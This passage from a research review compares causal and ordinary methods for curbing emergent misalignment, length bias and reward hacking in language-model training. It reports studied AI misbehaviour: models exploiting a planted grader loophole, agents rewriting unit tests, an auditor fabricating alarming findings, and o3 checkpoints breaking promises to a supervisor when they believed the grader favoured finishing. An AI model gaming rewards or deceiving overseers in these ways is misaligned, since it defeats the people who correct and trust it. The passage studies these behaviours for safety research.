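The results below are for insecure code in a model with 32 billion parameters. The CAFT figures appear to come from the original CAFT experiments.

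| | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code, the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The original model already wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time. The two versions of CAFT kept 83% and 88% of the increase over that baseline that ordinary fine-tuning produced, and GRASP kept 97% after three passes. The differences in misalignment are small in absolute terms, since 0.5% of the 800 test answers is four answers.

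GRASP depends on the spurious pattern being the strongest one in $\Delta W$. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this holds if the original model predicts the persona much less well than the task and the task is varied. If the persona's gradient is five times as large as the task's, and the task's gradient is spread evenly over 16 patterns, the overlap between the pattern found and the true one is at least $1-2/(5\times\sqrt{16})=0.9$ with unlimited data. But GRASP removes the strongest pattern whatever it represents. If the task is narrow and repetitive, that pattern could be the task itself, so developers would have to inspect it before removing it, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest.

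Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' most realistic test used financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70% of the posts leaned right politically. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. Both kinds of training made the model's financial advice worse, lowering its score from 1.69 to 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

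### Blocking features chosen by intervention

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) test the effects of features to choose which ones to restrict. They compare a normal model with a misaligned one and list the sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differs most. This step is only correlational, so they intervene on each candidate. Strengthening the feature should make the normal model misaligned, and weakening it should repair the misaligned one, with the directions reversed for features that are less active in the misaligned model. They keep the 20 features with the most reliable effects.

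Fine-tuning then adds a penalty when one of these features moves in the harmful direction. For a feature that promotes misalignment, with activity $z$ in the model being trained and $z_{\text{base}}$ in the original, the penalty is

$$\max(0,\;z-z_{\text{base}})^2$$

If the original activity is 2, a rise to 3 incurs a penalty of 1, and a fall to 1.5 incurs none. Unlike CAFT, this method does not suppress the feature's original activity.

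They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using six kinds of training data such as bad legal advice and insecure code. All six runs used features found with bad financial advice. On average, misalignment outside the training topic fell by 93%, while the share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. Penalising random features did not help, and choosing features by the size of the difference alone only partly helped.

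With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one didn't prevent this. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at the penalised layer with the original model's during generation, the misalignment disappeared, which suggests that it now came from other features at or before that layer. Penalising newly found features as well kept misalignment lower. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw a similar return when they used a labelled direction, but not with GRASP, which they tested for up to three passes through the data.

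In most of these experiments, the intended task was harmful, which made it easy to measure whether bad behaviour spread. This is harder for developers of ordinary assistants, because they may not know which unintended behaviour to look for.

### Training models to answer causal questions

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to answer causal questions, which differs from using causality in the training method, as above. Chen and colleagues came close to this by testing whether their models could correctly label both an original example and its edited version. Average accuracy on these pairs rose from 47.1% to 55.2%. This shows that the models became more sensitive to changes that matter, but their task was still to compare two sentences rather than answer causal questions.

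Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, train models directly on counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. They score factual and counterfactual answers together because a model needs both to judge whether the drug made the difference. They also test how far the training carries over to other reasoning problems.

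They did not test whether better causal answers led to better-aligned behaviour, such as less sycophancy or reward hacking. There is little reason to assume they would. A model that correctly predicts that flattery raises a user's rating could still flatter the user, and if its training rewards high ratings, that knowledge might help it flatter more effectively.

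## How causal methods compare with ordinary fixes

Most attempts to stop a policy from padding its answers or flattering users involve no causal claim. Developers penalize length, average several reward models, keep the policy close to its starting point, or replace the learned reward with a test. These fixes usually require fewer resources than causal methods, so a causal method is worth using only if it outperforms them as well as plain RLHF.

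### Taking length out of the score

The simplest fix is a length penalty:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ the price of each one. The trouble is that one price applies to every prompt. Suppose a reward model overpays for length by 0.4 points per 100 tokens on factual questions and not at all on requests for essays. A penalty of 0.2 points removes half the bias from the factual answers and creates a new bias against full essays. Lamparth and colleagues' penalty also had side effects, since it shortened answers but made them more confident and less accurate.

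Chen and colleagues introduced ODIN in 2024, which builds the length correction into the reward model. The model has two output heads that share one representation, and it is trained to predict preferences from the sum of their scores. Training also pushes the first head's score to correlate with length and the second head's score not to. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second head. Chen and colleagues reported that this almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and produced better policies. *Beyond Reward Hacking* objects that ODIN handles only one type of spurious correlation.

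Length-controlled evaluation corrects for length when comparing models, without changing how they are trained. Dubois and colleagues (2024) fitted a regression that predicts an AI judge's choices from the two models, the prompt and the difference in response length. They then calculated the win rate with the length difference set to zero. This raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's rankings and those of human voters on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. In Liu and colleagues' test of RRM, the adjustment widened the gap between the two policies' win rates from 2 points to 19.

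### Averaging reward models and holding the policy back

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for instance by averaging them. Weight averaging (WARM) instead averages the models' parameters, so only one reward model has to run during training. Ramé and colleagues (2024) reported that a summarisation policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model.

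Both methods reduce errors that differ between the models. Suppose five reward models each compute $c+0.5\,\ell+e_i$, where $c$ is correctness, $\ell$ is length and $e_i$ is an independent error with variance 1. Averaging cuts the variance of the error to 0.2 but leaves the $0.5\,\ell$ unchanged. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove more generally that training on a large enough ensemble matches training on the true reward if the errors average out to zero, but that reward hacking persists if the models share errors. Reward models that learn from the same labels will probably share a length bias.

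A stronger KL penalty (a larger $\beta$) limits how far the policy can exploit any error in the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the damage from an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with $1/\beta$. But the penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. If correctness $c$ and length $\ell$ are independent standard normal variables under the reference policy, and the reward is $c+b\,\ell$, the optimal policy raises average correctness by $1/\beta$ and average length by $b/\beta$, so doubling $\beta$ halves both changes.

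Now let true quality be $c-\ell^2$, so that answers far from the usual length are worse. The average gain in quality is

$$\frac1\beta-\frac{b^2}{\beta^2}$$

With $b=0.5$, the gain is 0.75 at $\beta=1$, peaks at 1 at $\beta=0.5$ and falls back to zero at $\beta=0.25$. A well-chosen KL penalty stops training near the peak. Halving the bias to $b=0.25$ raises the peak to 4, though the policy must move much further from the reference to reach it. Choosing the penalty well and reducing the bias therefore complement each other. A fair comparison between reward models would let each policy move equally far from the reference. Otherwise a method can win by loosening the penalty, and Xia and colleagues acknowledged that this might have happened with one version of DIPO.

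### New comparisons, tests and rubrics

Developers can also keep judging the current policy's outputs, as Ouyang and colleagues did with human raters. An AI judge makes this practical at every training step. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, an Anthropic report, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first rewarded each investigation on its own, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model in the same scenario worked better.

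Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing to hide, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. When these models made up half of each batch, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and stayed above 99 for avoiding false positives. This is ordinary data balancing, and it worked without a causal graph.

When an answer can be checked, a test can replace the reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives points for passing unit tests or reaching the right number. For less exact tasks, an AI judge can mark the answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Neither kind of reward is based on length itself, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that tests are narrow. A test that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess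 with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound proof. An AI judge's blind spots also carry over into the rewards it gives.

A test can also have a loophole. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a planted one. Within about 50 steps, ordinary reinforcement learning was earning close to 0.9 of the available reward, mostly by exploiting the loophole. Their remedy starts with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. It finds the strongest directions in which those steps changed the weights, then keeps only the part of each later gradient that lies along them. This is how the models did on problems without the loophole:

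| | Best point in training | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| Preference for flat minima | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.000 |
| Trusted directions, three versions | 0.522–0.541 | 0.516–0.532 | 0.510–0.529 |

The methods perform similarly at their best points in training, so a developer who knew exactly when to stop would gain little from the new one. But knowing when to stop requires a test without the loophole, and a developer who had such a test could have trained on it.

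### Direct comparisons

Most causal papers compare their method with plain RLHF or DPO, or with another causal method. The comparisons below instead use non-causal baselines that were also meant to improve training, or at least restrain it.

| Causal method | Model and data | Ordinary baseline | Outcome, causal method first | Did the test change the spurious correlation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance penalty, *Beyond Reward Hacking* | Llama-3 8B, AlpacaFarm | Length penalties | Generally higher win rates at a given length | No |
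| CausalRM, Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, dialogue with a planted phrase | InfoRM, which limits information | Reward model accuracy 70.6% and 66.8% | Yes, removed it |
| CausalRM, Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | GoalRM, which learns features of good answers | Policy accuracy 74.0% and 72.5% | No |
| Tie training, Moya and colleagues | Small neural network, synthetic pairs | More ordinary pairs, up to 128,000 | Accuracy about 70% and 25% | Yes, reversed it |
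| DRPO, Xu and colleagues | About 1 billion parameters, Reddit summaries | Closest of seven DPO variants | AI judge prefers DRPO 57.5% of the time | No |
| Causality-aware alignment, Xia, Yu and colleagues | GPT-2, web text | PPO with a KL penalty | Toxicity 0.10 and 0.13 on held-out classifiers | No |

None of these comparisons includes ODIN, an ensemble, weight averaging or new human judgements, which a developer would probably try first. The causal methods show modest gains on natural data. Their one very large gain comes from a test that reversed a planted correlation, where ordinary training was bound to fail.

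Feder and colleagues made the most useful comparison with balanced data, although they trained classifiers rather than chat models. On restaurant reviews with a planted correlation, accuracy was seven points higher with their matched rewrites than with reweighting of the original reviews. Rewriting can supply combinations that are missing from the original reviews, which reweighting cannot do.

### Is "causal" just a new name for regularization?

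Much of what the causal papers do is regularization, meaning any penalty or constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. ODIN removes the correlation between score and length, and the invariance penalty is stricter because it removes any statistical dependence between them. Both would rule out a reward for thoroughness if thorough answers were longer.

GRASP, by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, and the method of Deng and colleagues are even more alike. Both break down a weight change into its strongest patterns and then project gradients. GRASP removes the strongest pattern found in contaminated training from the gradients, while Deng and colleagues' method keeps the strongest patterns found in clean training. One paper explains this with a causal graph and the other with the geometry of optimization, but the algebra doesn't depend on either explanation.

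Some of these methods don't need their causal explanations. The weights in causality-aware alignment would be the same without the explanation based on instrumental variables, and CausalRM's limit on information seems to explain much of its success with the planted phrase. *Beyond Reward Hacking* says its method will learn "true" causality, and defines "true" in a footnote as what the user believes to be true.

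Still, calling a method regularization leaves open what it should penalise. The two-feature model of correctness and confidence makes the point in numbers. Write $\kappa$ for the strength of a penalty and $T$ for a matrix that says which weights it falls on. The weights after training are

$$v=2\,(\Sigma+\kappa T)^{-1}\mu$$

Weight decay, the most common regularizer, penalises all weights equally, so $T$ is the identity matrix. Ties that differ only in confidence give a $T$ with a single 1, in the place for confidence. With $\kappa=1/3$, which corresponds to making a quarter of the data ties, the results are:

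| | Weight on correctness | Weight on confidence | Confidence relative to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Weight decay | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Ties | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Weight decay makes the model rely relatively more on confidence. As it gets stronger, the ratio approaches 0.8, the ratio of the winners' raw leads on the two features. Ties penalise only the feature that shouldn't count, but the preference data doesn't identify that feature, so somebody has to assume that changing confidence doesn't change quality. This assumption is the causal part of the method, and if it is wrong, ties penalise something valuable.

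The causal assumption can also determine which of two plausible penalties to use. In the sycophancy test in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, the causal graph implied that winning answers should be compared only with each other, and likewise for losing answers. The penalty that did this worked far better than the one that pooled all answers. A developer who saw both as generic regularizers would have had to find this out by trial and error.

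Causal analysis can also show when the data can't determine the correct score, however the model is fitted. This happens when prompt type and the rater's objective always occur together, or when a developer knows only how often users copy answers. A regularized model still returns a score in both cases, with no sign that the score was determined by the regularization penalty rather than the data.

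So the objection applies to many of the algorithms, but not to the reasoning behind the better ones. Calling a method "causal" is informative when the paper states an assumption that could be false and then tests it by changing the feature in question. Tie training and RATE state such assumptions. Many of the other papers draw a causal graph and then report benchmark scores that would look the same if the graph were wrong.

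### Why the evidence is weaker than the scores suggest

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to how well the policy trained with it will perform. In Yang and colleagues' tests on new mathematics problems, GoalRM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with it was more than five points more accurate. Tien and colleagues trained robots with reward models that were over 90% accurate, and the robots still failed.

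A formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues helps to explain the mismatch. When a developer trains optimally on a learned reward $r$, the change in the true reward $r^*$ for a given prompt is

$$\Delta=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r^*,\;\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

The exponential gives almost all the weight to the few answers with the highest learned scores, while test accuracy counts every pair equally. Suppose a reward model's only error is to score one bad answer one point above all the others, which have equal scores. The reference policy writes this answer once in 1,000 tries. Only 0.2% of random pairs include it, so the error barely affects test accuracy, but the optimal policy writes it 13% of the time at $\beta=0.2$ and 96% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. Crome's gains on RewardBench are a good sign, but they can't rule out such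 an error, and selecting the best of 32 answers still made outcomes on harmful prompts less safe.

The judges are another weak point, because when the same AI model supplies the labels and scores the results, learning its biases looks like success. Length-controlled win rates reduce the effect of length bias, but not of shared preferences for tone or formatting. The judge's instructions also affect the scores, as with the preference for brevity in Xu and colleagues' test on summaries.

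Planted correlations make experiments clean because the researchers know exactly what should not matter. They are also far easier to correct for than natural ones. A stock phrase is either there or not, deleting it changes nothing else, and it predicts the label at a rate the researchers chose. Length, by contrast, varies with thoroughness, hedging and the difficulty of the question. Results don't always carry over even between planted tests. For example, the invariance penalty was much less effective against an agreement phrase in Ng and colleagues' experiments than in its developers' own.

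### What a better reward model leaves unsolved

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits. A policy can inflate surface features such as length, invent reasoning that leads to a rewarded answer, manipulate the judge, or tamper with the tests and tools around it. Most causal methods for reward models deal with surface features, for example by adding an invariance penalty on length, which won't stop a coding agent from rewriting its unit tests.

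A deeper problem would remain even with a perfect reward. If the grader, meaning whatever scores the policy's outputs, always rewards exactly what the user wants, a policy that tries to serve the user will write the same answers as one that tries to work out what the grader rewards. Both earn the same rewards, so nothing in training favours the first. This is missing overlap, as in a dataset where every correct answer is also the confident one.

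Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describe the experiments more fully in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They separate the two policies by changing what a model believes:

1. Choose two ways of writing code that are equally good, such as list comprehensions and for-loops in Python.
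2. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards comprehensions, and as many in which users prefer loops.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies ordinary coding tasks that mention neither preference, and count the comprehensions.

With $G$ for the grader's preference and $U$ for the users', the measure is

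$$\text{gap}=P(\text{comprehension}\mid G=\text{comp.},\,U=\text{loop})-P(\text{comprehension}\mid G=\text{loop},\,U=\text{comp.})$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. A simpler experiment, teaching a model only what the grader likes, had failed. Models trained to please one known party shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, because they inferred that the party they were trained to please would want the same thing. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences blocks that inference. Stating the conflict in the prompt also works poorly, because capable models may recognise it as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

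Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

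They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. A further experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. Documents set the grader against the leadership on whether finishing or honesty mattered more. The share of runs in which the model broke its promise was:

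| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model looks more honest than the early one if it believes that the grader wants honesty, and far less honest if it doesn't. An evaluation that covered only one of these cases would miss this. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations, including that later checkpoints simply absorb documents better, and found none adequate. The rise in the belief's effect was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations.

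It is unclear how far the finding generalises. Training gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its average gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points, but the gap for a similar model based on Kimi K2.5 rose only from 2 to 15. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. However, this was a course project, and Olmo's training may differ from o3's in ways that matter.

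A better reward model would still help. When a flawed grader's scores conflict with what the user wants, training rewards the policy for following the grader, and debiasing the reward removes some of those conflicts. But debiasing can't teach the policy to follow the user instead of the grader, because if the two always agreed, no training example would require choosing between them.

Training on more varied data, a standard cure for spurious features, may make reward-seeking worse. A habit such as skipping difficult tests is rewarded in only some environments, while attention to the grader is rewarded in all of them. If a developer spreads 1,000 training steps evenly over 100 environments instead of one, a habit that works in a single environment is reinforced for 10 steps instead of 1,000. Attention to the grader is still reinforced for all 1,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking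 becomes dominant when there is enough variety, even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a formal account of which training pressures make a trait more common, and also predicts that more variety, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

Methods that search for whatever predicts reward in every environment do not protect against reward-seeking. They discard response length because its link to reward changes from one setting to the next, but they would keep what the grader wants, because it causes the reward and so predicts it in every setting. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training.
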